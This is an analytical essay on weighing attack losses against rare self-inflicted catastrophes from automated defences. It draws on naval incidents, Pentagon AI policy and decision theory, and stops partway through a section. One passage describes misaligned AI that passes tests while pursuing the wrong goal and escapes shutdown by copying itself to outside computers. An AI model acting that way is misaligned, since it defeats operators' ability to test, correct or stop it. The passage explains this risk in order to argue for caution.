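# Decision rules for weighing the losses an attacker is likely to inflict against a rare catastrophe caused by one's own automated defence

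## The choice between likely losses from an attacker and a rare disaster of one's own making

Anyone who defends a ship, a power grid or a computer network against sudden attack must decide in advance how much the defences may do without a person's approval. If a person must approve every response, some responses will come too late, and the defender will suffer losses that a faster system would have prevented. Letting the system act by itself avoids most of those losses but creates a small chance that it will act wrongly and do far more damage than the attacker would have done. Decision theorists, philosophers and risk analysts have proposed several rules for making this choice. The rules tend to lead to different choices when nobody knows how likely such an error is or how much damage it could do.

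A defender can err by failing to act on a real attack or by acting on a false one. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, because requiring more evidence before acting lets more real attacks through, while requiring less makes the defender more likely to mistake innocent aircraft or network traffic for an attack. The US Navy made both errors in the Persian Gulf within fourteen months, during the Iran-Iraq War.

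### Two ships in the Persian Gulf

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark. Thirty-seven of the crew died, and the ship never fired a weapon. The official inquiry, released in redacted form (Department of the Navy, 2018), found that the crew had known about the aircraft for most of an hour and had tracked it continuously on their own radar for the last eight minutes. They knew that it was Iraqi, that it could carry Exocets, and that it was flying the sort of path Iraqi pilots used to attack ships. Staff officers had told them in February that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger.

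They had also seen many such flights end harmlessly. Iraqi pilots had flown about 330 of these missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them an American warship, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. The officer in charge of the combat information centre, the room from which a crew fights the ship, assumed this plane would fly past too. About six minutes before the first missile struck, a radar operator asked for permission to send the standard radio warning, and the officer answered, "No, wait." Two minutes later the Mirage turned toward the ship, but nobody in the room noticed until the pilot was already firing.

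The Stark had a Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that can shoot down incoming missiles by itself in automatic mode. The captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters three days after the attack that the crew normally kept it in manual because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. Brindel also said, in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, that the crew was switching the gun to automatic when the first missile struck, but the inquiry found that the gun stayed in stand-by throughout. Another crewman had turned off the audible missile alarm because, he said, it sounded too easily. Both precautions spared the crew false alarms but made a real attack harder to stop.

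Automatic mode might not have saved the ship. The U.S. Naval Institute points out that the missiles came in near the edge of the gun's field of fire, and the crew had not test-fired the gun since March. But the crew could have tried milder measures, like those the destroyer USS Coontz took three days earlier when another Iraqi Mirage approached. The Coontz's crew radioed the pilot at 39 miles, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, put a missile on the launcher rail and armed the chaff launchers, which throw up decoys for a missile's radar. The pilot never turned toward the ship. None of those steps could have hurt an innocent pilot, so a defender has options between waiting and shooting.

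On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed some 290 people. The crew believed they were tracking an Iranian F-14 fighter, for several reasons. The Iranian military shared the airfield at Bandar Abbas and had recently moved F-14s there. There had been intelligence warnings of an attack around the Fourth of July. The aircraft was heading for the ship and did not answer repeated radio warnings, and the crew briefly picked up an identification signal they associated with F-14s.

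The ship's own recordings showed an ordinary airliner. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) established that the aircraft was inside its assigned airway, was transmitting the code the control tower had given it, and climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit. Yet in the last minute or so a crewman reported that it was descending toward the ship. The officer advising the captain passed this on without checking the console in front of him, which showed the altitude rising. The captain, Will Rogers, had already let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark at which he had said he would fire. With less than a minute left to decide, he fired.

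After the attack on the Stark, commanders gave American captains in the Gulf revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to be shot at before responding. The revision pushed captains toward firing sooner, but that does not establish that it caused the Vincennes to shoot down the airliner. The earlier orders had already told captains not to absorb a first attack, and the Vincennes was fighting Iranian small boats when the Airbus took off.

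The consequences for the officers perhaps differed too. The Navy reprimanded the Stark's captain and weapons officer, and both careers ended (Los Angeles Times, *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*). The Pentagon cleared Rogers and his crew (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). The charges against the Stark's officers concerned their ship's readiness, so the contrast is not an official ruling on which error is worse, though an officer at sea might have read it as one.

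Both disasters involved human decisions rather than failures of automation. Someone aboard the Stark held fire, and someone aboard the Vincennes turned the firing key even though the ship's radar system had collected accurate data. Human approval can also produce false alarms on land. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorising fire on the wrong position after radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners had all pointed to it. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still opposes taking humans out of lethal decisions in close ground combat and argues that machines cannot supply the judgement it needs, but allows that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or at high altitude.

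Machines have made both errors too. *Off Target* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites the Patriot air-defence missile as an example. In 1991 a software timing error let an Iraqi Scud missile through, and 28 American soldiers died. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied airmen.

### The Pentagon's position

The United States government has taken a public position on this kind of trade-off. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, sent senior Pentagon leaders a strategy for making the armed forces "AI-first". Under the heading "Speed Wins", he directed them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment here means the degree to which an AI system pursues what its operators intend.

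The sentence concerns how fast the department adopts AI, not who may fire, and Hegseth follows it with an order for measures of deployment speed. Elsewhere in the memo he asks for the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release and sets up a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by statute. But the comparison is still between the harm from being slow and the harm from one's own system going wrong, as it was on the ships. The unclassified text contains no probability for either and no estimate of the losses, so the reader has to take the word "outweigh" on trust.

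One argument for the memo's position comes from a debate between two teams of Harvard students, summarised in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*. The team defending the strategy argued that the most dangerous risk is falling behind technologically, so an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one tomorrow. Their opponents answered that speed and innovation do not produce security by themselves.

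In reply, CNAS calls the department's urgency appropriate and accepts that it brings some extra tolerance for risk, but argues that misalignment differs from ordinary unreliability. A system that has learned the wrong goal can pass every test because that goal happens to produce the right behaviour under test conditions. Its mistakes are more likely to compound because it keeps pursuing the same goal, and making it more capable may make the problem worse. Some failures may also be irreversible, because operators lose most of their means of changing a model or shutting it down once it has copied itself to outside computers and can run there.

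Abou-Elias and Hartung write in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that the department will judge success by how quickly it adopts new technology rather than by whether the technology is reliable, and that the memo has no detailed guidance on complying with the laws of war. This is a serious objection to a claim that the risk of moving too slowly outweighs the risk of unreliable technology, because a department that tracks only its speed will learn very little about the second risk.

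The push for speed has continued. On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*). In September, critics at a Washington hearing warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In October, a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects do not always follow the department's guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). At the start of December, Vincent described new deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to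 firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Options, states and losses

Writing down the parts of a decision makes it easier to check a claim that one risk outweighs another. Decision theorists divide a problem into the options a defender can choose from and the states, or ways the world might turn out, that the defender does not choose. Each combination of an option and a state gives an outcome, which here is a loss. A decision rule is a procedure for choosing an option based on these losses, with or without probabilities for the states.

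The defender in this example has three options. Under human approval, a person must approve every defensive action before it happens. Under limited automation, the system acts by itself but can use only a fixed set of less damaging measures. Under full automation, the system detects and acts by itself, with no limit on its actions.

There are also three states. In a calm year, nothing happens. In a year with a fast attack, an attacker does the damage before a person could approve a response. In the third state, something happens that would make an automated system malfunction, such as a faulty sensor or a freak signal.

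| Option | Calm | Fast attack | Condition that triggers a malfunction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human approval | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Limited automation | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| Full automation | 2 | 10 | 10,000 |
| **Baseline probability per year** | **0.799** | **0.2** | **0.001** |

These numbers are invented, and the unit of loss is arbitrary. The small losses in calm years come from the everyday running of an automated system. In a fast attack, the defender loses 100 if every response has to wait for a person, 40 if the system can take mild measures at once, and 10 if it can take any measure at once.

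The last state is the condition that sets off a malfunction, rather than the malfunction itself, because a state must be able to occur whichever option the defender picks. The stray F-14 signal on the Vincennes is an example. It may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, carried to the ship by unusual atmospheric conditions that would have existed under any system of command. In the table, a defender with human approval loses nothing in this state, because a person looks at the false alarm and dismisses it. With limited automation, the system acts on the alarm and does 60 units of harm. With full automation, it does 10,000, a hundred times the worst that the attacker can do. Losses caused by the defender's own system acting wrongly are self-inflicted failures.

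The 0 for human approval is generous, since a human approved the shot that killed everyone aboard Flight 655. The table also omits the case in which a real attack and a false alarm occur together, which the Vincennes faced. It assumes the chance of attack is the same under every option, although an adversary who can see the defender's choice may react to it.

One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A defender can discard a dominated option without estimating how likely each state is, so it makes sense to look for dominated options first.

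None of the three options beats another in every case. Human approval has the lowest losses in a calm year (0, against 1 for limited automation and 2 for full automation) and when the trigger occurs (0, against 60 and 10,000), but the highest in a fast attack (100, against 40 and 10). Limited automation is never the best option, but that alone is not a reason to drop it, because neither alternative beats it in all three cases.

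If better engineering let people approve responses quickly enough to cut the loss from a fast attack from 100 to 10, human approval would dominate both other options and the defender would face no trade-off. Otherwise, the defender has to accept a worse result in one state to get a better one in another. The philosopher Gregory Kavka described the same structure in nuclear deterrence.

How the defender should make that exchange depends partly on how reliable the estimates are. At the baseline probabilities, a fast attack comes about once in five years, which is often enough to learn from, while the trigger comes about once in a thousand years. If the trigger's annual probability is 0.001, the chance of going twenty years without seeing it is about 98 per cent. If the true probability is ten times higher, the chance is still about 82 per cent, so twenty years without the trigger barely helps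 to show which probability is correct. Deep uncertainty exists when the people involved do not know the probabilities, or cannot agree on them or on the model that links actions to results.

The 10,000 may be no more certain than the 0.001. A real malfunction could do a little damage or a great deal, and a single number represents that whole range. This is risky if the distribution of losses has a fat tail, meaning that extreme losses are common enough to dominate the average or even make it infinite.

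Finally, the table does not distinguish permanent losses from repairable ones. It gives 100 units of irreversible loss, which no later choice can undo, the same weight as 100 units of damage that a shipyard could repair. The crew of the Stark put out the fires and returned the ship to port, but the deaths of 37 people in that attack and 290 on Flight 655 were permanent.

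## Expected loss and the break-even failure probability

The usual way to choose between risky options is to compare their expected losses. The defender multiplies each possible loss by its probability, adds the results and picks the option with the lowest total. Under human approval, only the fast attack causes a loss, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 100, or 20 units a year. Limited automation has an expected loss of (0.799 × 1) + (0.2 × 40) + (0.001 × 60), or about 8.9. Full automation has an expected loss of (0.799 × 2) + (0.2 × 10) + (0.001 × 10,000), or about 13.6.

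Limited automation therefore has the lowest expected loss, even though it is not the best option in any single state. Full automation comes second, and 10 of its 13.6 units of expected loss come from a malfunction that happens once in a thousand years. Full automation's lead over human approval therefore depends mostly on the probability of that malfunction, which the defender has had the least chance to estimate from observation.

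### How far the failure probability can move

One way to handle a doubtful probability is to find the value at which the decision would change. Let p be the yearly probability of the condition that triggers a malfunction. If the chance of an attack stays at 0.2, the chance of a calm year is 0.8 − p. Full automation then has an expected loss of 2 × (0.8 − p) + 2 + 10,000p, or 3.6 + 9,998p, while human approval has an expected loss of 20 whatever p is. The two are equal at the break-even failure probability, p = 16.4 / 9,998, which is about 0.0016, or roughly once in 600 years. The 16.4 is how much less full automation loses than human approval in an average year if it never malfunctions, and the 9,998 is the extra loss when a malfunction replaces a calm year.

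| Yearly probability of the malfunction condition | Human approval | Limited automation | Full automation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 8.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.6 |
| 0.002 | 20 | 8.9 | 23.6 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 9.4 | 103.6 |

If the true probability is 0.002 rather than 0.001, full automation goes from clearly better than human approval to clearly worse.

Limited automation is much less sensitive to p. It beats full automation when p is above about 0.0005 and beats human approval when p is below about 0.19, so a defender who chooses it needs only a rough estimate of p. But this depends on the limit holding. If a faulty system could get past its restrictions and do 10,000 units of damage, limited automation would have the same problem as full automation and fewer of the benefits.

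The break-even probability also depends on the other entries. If attacks come once in ten years instead of once in five, it falls to about 0.0007. If a malfunction causes a loss of 20,000 instead of 10,000, it falls to about 0.0008. Either change makes human approval better than full automation at the baseline probability of 0.001. A defender who overestimates the threat of attack will therefore automate too readily, even if their estimate of the system's reliability is accurate.

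A claim like Hegseth's, that one risk outweighs another, amounts to claiming that the failure probability is below the break-even figure. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* similarly faults the US Nuclear Posture Review for not comparing the risk of a surprise attack with the risk of an inappropriate launch, and argues that the first risk is probably not significant.

*A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* (Booker and Musman, 2020) describes an automated cyber defence that picks the response with the highest expected reward. In its small test network, the defender earns 10 points for every step without a serious breach and loses 800 when an attacker reaches a target machine. Resetting one machine loses 30 points, and resetting all of them loses 50. When the sensors made mistakes, the best policies were surprisingly complicated, and some would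 be too subtle for a person to apply in a hurry, which is a fair argument for automation. However, the most the defender's own system can lose through an unnecessary reset is 50 points, a sixteenth of the loss from a breach. Automation will nearly always look good in a model like this, because it leaves out the possibility that the defence itself causes a disaster.

### When to act on a single alarm

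The yearly comparison helps a defender choose a policy, but whoever runs or programs the system also has to decide what to do when an alarm goes off.

Responding is worthwhile if the probability of an attack, multiplied by the cost of missing it, is greater than the probability of no attack, multiplied by the cost of a wrongful response. The evidence comes in through Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information. In its simplest form, the odds of an attack after the alarm equal the odds before the alarm multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the alarm is if an attack is under way than if nothing is happening. Putting these together gives the rule that Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, derive for attack warning:

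Act only if the likelihood ratio > (prior odds against an attack) × (cost of a wrongful response / cost of a missed attack).

Suppose the chance of an attack at any given moment is 1 in 100,000 and a wrongful response causes 100 times the loss of a missed attack. The prior odds against an attack are 99,999 to 1, so the alarm needs a likelihood ratio of about ten million to justify a response. Even a sensor that catches every attack would have to raise a false alarm on fewer than one in ten million occasions without an attack.

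This is a very demanding standard. A sensor with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand has a likelihood ratio of 1,000 at best, and after it goes off the chance of a real attack is still only about 1%. A second sensor of the same quality, if its errors are independent, raises the combined ratio to a million and the chance of an attack to about 91%. The defender should still wait, although most people would act at that point, because there is a 9% chance that the response would be wrongful, and a wrongful response would cause a hundred times the loss of a missed attack.

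Milder measures need much weaker evidence. In the loss table, a fully automated system loses 10,000 if it responds wrongly and saves 90 if it responds to a real attack (by reducing the loss from 100 to 10), so the ratio of loss to saving is about 111. A system restricted to mild measures loses 60 if it is wrong and saves 60 if it is right. Its ratio of loss to saving is 1, and with the same prior it needs a likelihood ratio of only about 100,000. The crew of the Coontz could sensibly radio the pilot and turn their ship on evidence that would not have justified firing.

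The US military has set its warning standards along these lines, although it has not published a formula. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, examines a 2011 instruction that the government released in redacted form. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in the field, commanders want the fastest possible warning and accept more false reports to get it, because a false report sends soldiers to shelter. Warning of a nuclear attack on North America has to be unambiguous because a false report might start a nuclear war, so operators look for confirmation from both infrared satellites and radar. The same satellites feed both warning systems. According to the instruction, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

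When warnings do little harm, the rule favours acting on very thin evidence. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) modelled an intelligence analyst who must decide each half-day whether to alert a superior or wait for more information, and applied the model to the ten days before Pearl Harbor. American listening stations picked up nothing from the Japanese carriers after 26 November 1941, and some analysts took this as a sign that the carriers were still at home. The analyst in the model treats each further period of silence as evidence of a possible attack, since a fleet on its way to Hawaii would have good reason to keep quiet.

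The analyst never considers an attack on Hawaii likely. Manila Bay always seems a far more probable target, and even on 6 December the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week is only 2.5%. Yet the best decision in the model is to issue an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack. Blum and Paté-Cornell set the loss from a missed attack on Oahu at 1 and the loss from an alert at 0.00001, so even a tiny probability of attack justifies an alert. The analyst waits until 2 December only because the fleet needs about two days' notice and delaying has a small benefit.

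They admit that they found no record of what American commanders thought these outcomes were worth, and that the date of the alert is sensitive to the loss from a missed attack. They also assume that war will come eventually, so an alert in their model can be premature but never false. That makes warning look somewhat better than it would in a long peace, when repeated alerts can teach people to ignore them. The exercise still shows that an analyst can be right to send a warning that is almost certainly mistaken, a useful contrast with the missile example, where a crew can be right to hold fire when an attack is 91% likely.

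### How wide the estimates are

All of this assumes that someone can estimate the probabilities. The most detailed public attempt to do so for a self-inflicted catastrophe is probably *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013). The paper estimates the annual probability that the United States or Russia will launch nuclear missiles because of a false alarm.

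They used a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the disaster and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. Some events have to happen together. In calm times, for example, a false alarm leads to a launch only if it is serious enough for officers to convene a threat assessment conference, they take it to the national leadership, and the leader decides to launch. Other events are alternatives, such as a sensor fault or a terrorist's nuclear bomb mistaken for the start of a missile attack. The analyst multiplies the rate of each false alarm by the probabilities of the other conditions required for a launch, then adds up the alternatives.

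In a crisis, a country may also act on a first alarm from a single type of sensor if nobody can explain it before the time to decide runs out. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries wait for satellites and radar to agree in normal times but would act on either one when tension is high. This fits the likelihood-ratio rule. If the prior chance of an attack rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the ratio needed in the earlier example falls from ten million to about 9,900. This lower threshold also makes a false alarm more dangerous in a crisis. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, Marsh (1985) found accidental war not very probable if the United States waits for stronger evidence of an attack, but significantly more likely if it launches on warning.

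The inputs are a mixture of old records and guesses. From 1977 to 1983, American warning officers held between 43 and 255 low-level conferences a year, and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. Barrett and colleagues assume that these rates still apply and that Russia's are similar. They put the yearly chance of a US-Russian crisis between 0 and 6%, with 2% most likely, based on one Cuban Missile Crisis in about fifty years. The hardest input to estimate is the chance that a leader who believes the warning would launch. In an online appendix, Barrett and colleagues report finding one relevant case in calm times, the Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995, and none in a crisis. So for a crisis they treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

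They then ran the calculation 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. The mean yearly probability of inadvertent nuclear war was 0.02 and the median was 0.009. The middle 90% of results fell between 0.0002 and 0.07, so the top of the range is 350 times the bottom. If a launch is possible only during a crisis, the range is 0.00001 to 0.05, a factor of 5,000.

By their reckoning, 37 years without such a war are enough to reject an average estimate above about 0.08, but little else. Hellman, a Stanford engineer whose work supplied their estimate for crises, aims only to get the yearly probability of nuclear war right to within a factor of ten, or a few factors of ten if necessary. *A model for the probability of nuclear war* (Baum, De Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out a fuller model of how such a war could begin but gives no probability, because the analysis would have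 been too much for one paper.

In the loss table, the choice between human approval and full automation reverses when the failure probability doubles from 0.001 to 0.002. An estimate with a spread close to that of the nuclear estimate would span far more than this twofold difference, so it could not show which option is better. A defender's own system may be easier to study than the nuclear forces of two countries, and engineers can test it. But their estimate would need to be hundreds of times more precise than the nuclear one to decide between the options by measurement alone.

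Does the spread matter, though? *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* raises this question for nuclear warning, where the probabilities are often fuzzy. For someone who minimises expected loss, the answer is strictly no. The expected loss rises in a straight line with p, so only the average of the possible values of p counts, and the defender can ignore how widely they are scattered. (A defender who does not trust any single average can work with a range of probabilities instead, but that calls for a different rule.)

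In the nuclear estimate, a few very bad results pull the average up to more than twice the median, or typical, value. If a defender's uncertainty had the same shape and a median of 0.001, the average would be about 0.0022, and human approval would beat full automation. An engineer who reports a best guess of 0.001 could mean either the median or the average. The average also depends on the highest values the analyst is willing to consider, which are usually the least well supported. In the nuclear estimate, treating every launch probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely noticeably affects the final figure of 0.02.

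### Very small claimed failure rates

A vendor might avoid this difficulty by claiming that the failure probability is far below the break-even figure. If the system fails once in a million years, full automation has an expected loss of about 3.6, much lower than that of the alternatives.

Three researchers at Oxford explained why nobody should take such a claim at face value. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, a safety analysis gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that the analysis is correct. The probability the defender needs has to allow for the other possibility too:

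P(disaster) = P(disaster if the analysis is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

If there is a 1% chance that the analysis behind the one-in-a-million claim is wrong, and the yearly failure rate is 20% when it is, the overall failure probability is about 0.002. The case where the analysis is right contributes about 0.000001 of this, and the case where it is wrong contributes 0.002. The total is two thousand times the claimed rate and above the break-even figure of 0.0016, so full automation goes from the best of the three options to the worst. The claimed rate has almost no effect on the total, which would still be 0.002 if the vendor improved the rate to one in a billion.

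A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Errors can enter through the background theory, the model of the particular system, or the arithmetic. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test were experts who understood the underlying physics and knew that the stakes were high, but they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

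Physicists calculated that a collider at Brookhaven in New York had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of producing matter that would destroy the Earth. They relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not already destroyed it. The collider had been running for five years when two other researchers noticed a gap in this argument. Nobody could have observed the Earth being destroyed, so its survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. The corrected estimate was lower, so the mistake did no harm, but a flaw in such an important analysis had gone unnoticed for years. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist, Mangano, speaking of even smaller probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

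Doubt about the analysis can raise or lower a moderate probability estimate, but it pushes a one-in-a-million estimate up, because nearly any other value is higher. In the loss table, this affects the failure rate much more than the chance of an attack. The chance of an attack is 0.2, and a 1% chance that this figure is completely wrong can move it only to somewhere between 0.198 and 0.208. The same doubt about a one-in-a-million failure rate can multiply it by thousands.

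The effect does not always favour caution, however. In the alarm example, the prior chance of an attack was also very small, at 1 in 100,000. If there is a 1% chance that intelligence officers have misjudged the enemy and the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the prior roughly doubles and the evidence needed to act halves. But the same correction applies to the sensor's false-alarm rate. Suppose its makers claim one false alarm in ten million, but there is a 1% chance that they are wrong and the real rate is one in a thousand. The likelihood ratio then falls from ten million to about 100,000. This hundredfold drop far outweighs the doubling of the prior, so the defender has even less reason to respond than before.

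The weakest part of the argument is its estimate of the failure rate when the analysis is flawed. The 20% in the example is invented, and Ord and colleagues agree that this is the hardest term to estimate. At 2%, the total falls to 0.0002 and full automation is the best option again. As the Brookhaven case shows, a system can be safe even if the analysis of it is flawed. But a vendor who wants credit for a tiny failure rate should also address this one, because the decision depends on it and hardly at all on the advertised rate.

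If a second team reaches the same conclusion by a different method, and its chance of error is also 1%, the chance that both are wrong is one in ten thousand. The risk from model error then drops to 0.00002, well below any of the break-even figures. This calculation holds only if the two teams' errors are independent. Teams that use the same simulator, or test on the same recorded attacks, may well share a blind spot.

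Critics have also worried that the argument would rule out every action, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no more reason to expect disaster from dropping the pencil than from holding it, so the two tiny risks cancel out. An automated weapon is different because there is a plausible way for it to cause a disaster.

### Choices made only once

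The simplest argument for minimising expected loss is that it gives the lowest total loss in the long run. If a thousand bases face the choice in the loss table, and their failures are independent, they will lose about 13,600 units a year in total under full automation and about 20,000 under human approval. About one base will suffer a disaster each year, but the savings at the others will exceed its loss. The argument fails if all the bases run the same software, because one bad update could make them all fail together. It also requires the average loss to converge, which may not happen if losses are fat-tailed.

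A single defender with full automation, however, has about a 98% chance of going twenty years without a malfunction, in which case it loses around 72 units, compared with 400 under human approval. In the other 2% of cases, it loses 10,000 or more. Neither outcome is close to the average, so it is reasonable to ask why the average should matter to a single defender.

The traditional answer is about consistency. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few conditions must act as if maximising expected utility, even when a gamble is taken only once. Utility is a number that measures how good or bad an outcome is for that person. The most important condition is, roughly, that if two options give the same result in some state, that state should not affect the choice between them.

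Someone can be cautious about disasters without abandoning expected utility, because utility does not have to be proportional to money or lives. If losing 10,000 is more than a hundred times as bad as losing 100, perhaps because the defender could not recover, then the numbers assigned to those losses should reflect this. Squaring every loss is an extreme way to do it. The expected squared loss is about 100,000 for full automation, 2,000 for human approval and about 320 for limited automation, so full automation falls from second place to last.

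The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a person may value each outcome correctly and still care about how the outcomes are spread, for example by giving more weight to the worst that could happen. The economist Maurice Allais gave a famous example. Many people would take a certain million dollars over a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing, but would also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No assignment of utilities can make both choices maximise expected utility, yet Buchak thinks a reasonable person could make them.

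In Buchak's theory, the decision-maker values an option by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted according to the probability of doing at least that well. Under ordinary expected utility, the weight is the probability itself. A cautious person might square it, so that an 80% chance of an improvement counts as 64%.

With squared probabilities, the loss is 36 for human approval (100 minus 64), about 24.9 for full automation and about 15.1 for limited automation. The ranking is the same as before because the extra caution counts against human approval's 20% chance of a bad outcome as well as against the catastrophe. The break-even failure probability falls only slightly, from 0.00164 to about 0.00156. Human approval would be better than full automation at the baseline only if the defender raised the probabilities to roughly the eighth power. An even chance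 of an improvement would then count for less than half a per cent, which very few people could accept in their other decisions.

For the same reason, a shortcut that Ord and colleagues use does not work here. They avoid the dispute about risk aversion by noting that a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss, whether or not one is risk-averse. That is enough to show that a danger deserves attention, but not to rank two risky options, because risk aversion makes both worse.

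Critics of Buchak's theory mostly object to its consequences for sequences of choices. Briggs argued in 2015 that a person who violates the consistency condition can follow a plan that is worse in every state of the world than some available alternative. Such a person may also refuse free information, which Buchak accepts can sometimes be rational. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg object that the theory properly applies to a person's whole life rather than to one gamble at a time, and that on that scale it may not explain the Allais choices. A defender likewise faces many risks besides the one in the table, and the worst overall outcome may be unrelated to the automated system.

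Defenders of the theory can reply that a person can choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it. People often find this hard because the plan can look wrong when it is time to act. Programming an automatic response makes it easier, but also removes the chance to reconsider if the alarm turns out to be false.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people who manage risks must use such rough probabilities when they cannot avoid choosing. Doing nothing is another option with its own risks, and probabilities in this kind of work are often imprecise and disputed. The paper is right that the choice is unavoidable, since a commander who refuses to estimate the failure rate still ends up with one of the three options. But the need to choose does not by itself show that the choice should rest on a single expected figure, particularly when changing the estimate by a factor of two is enough to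 reverse the choice.

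## Fat tails: when the worst cases dominate the average

The loss table assigns every malfunction the same loss, 10,000 units, but real malfunctions vary in severity. Most might lock some users out of a network or send a missile into empty sea, and a few might start a war. In principle, the defender can still apply the expected-loss rule by replacing the 10,000 with the average loss per malfunction. But if the losses have a fat tail, the defender may be unable to estimate that average.

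### A Pareto distribution in the loss table

The usual model for losses like these is the Pareto distribution, which the economist Vilfredo Pareto first used to describe incomes. It has a smallest possible loss, set here at 1,000, and an exponent, a, which controls how fast larger losses become rare:

Probability that a malfunction costs more than x = (1,000 / x)^a

When a is 1, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare. Each tenfold range of losses, such as 1,000 to 10,000 or 10,000 to 100,000, then adds the same amount to the average. There is no largest range, so the average is infinite. When a is above 1, each range adds less than the one before, and the average is 1,000a / (a − 1).

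| Exponent a | Median loss per malfunction | Average loss per malfunction | Expected yearly loss under full automation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | 1,590 | 3,000 | 6.6 |
| 1.1 | 1,880 | 11,000 | 14.6 |
| 1.05 | 1,940 | 21,000 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 2,000 | infinite | infinite |

In the last column, the yearly probability of a malfunction stays at 0.001. Human approval still has an expected loss of 20 and limited automation one of 8.9, so full automation is the best option when a is 1.5, the second best when a is 1.1 and the worst when a is 1.05. Full automation has a lower expected loss than human approval only when a is above about 1.065.

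The median hardly changes between 1.1 and 1.05, so a typical malfunction looks much the same at either value. At 1.1, the worst 1% of malfunctions account for about two-thirds of the average loss, and the other 99% cause an average loss of about 3,800 each. An engineer who had seen only ordinary malfunctions, and took 3,800 as the overall average, would wrongly rank full automation first.

A defender also could not measure the exponent closely enough. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) gives the standard formula, in which the standard error of the exponent a is about a divided by the square root of the number of malfunctions observed. Telling 1.065 from 1.10 at two standard errors would take about 3,700 malfunctions. If each base had one malfunction per thousand years, a thousand independent bases would need about 3,700 years to collect them. Averaging the losses directly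 is even less practical. Nassim Taleb estimates in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that an average as steady as one from 30 observations of a bell curve would take about a hundred billion observations of a Pareto distribution in which the largest fifth of cases make up four-fifths of the total.

Engineers can trigger faults on a test range and count them much faster than this. But the size of the loss also depends on things outside the system, such as whether a neighbouring country retaliates, and no test range can reproduce those.

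### The damage from attacks

The table also assigns a single loss, 100, to a missed attack. Standley and colleagues at the US National Defense University ran into the same difficulty. Their likelihood-ratio rule for responding to an alarm requires a figure for the loss from a missed attack, and they looked for one in the Correlates of War database, which records combat deaths in wars from 1816 to 2007.

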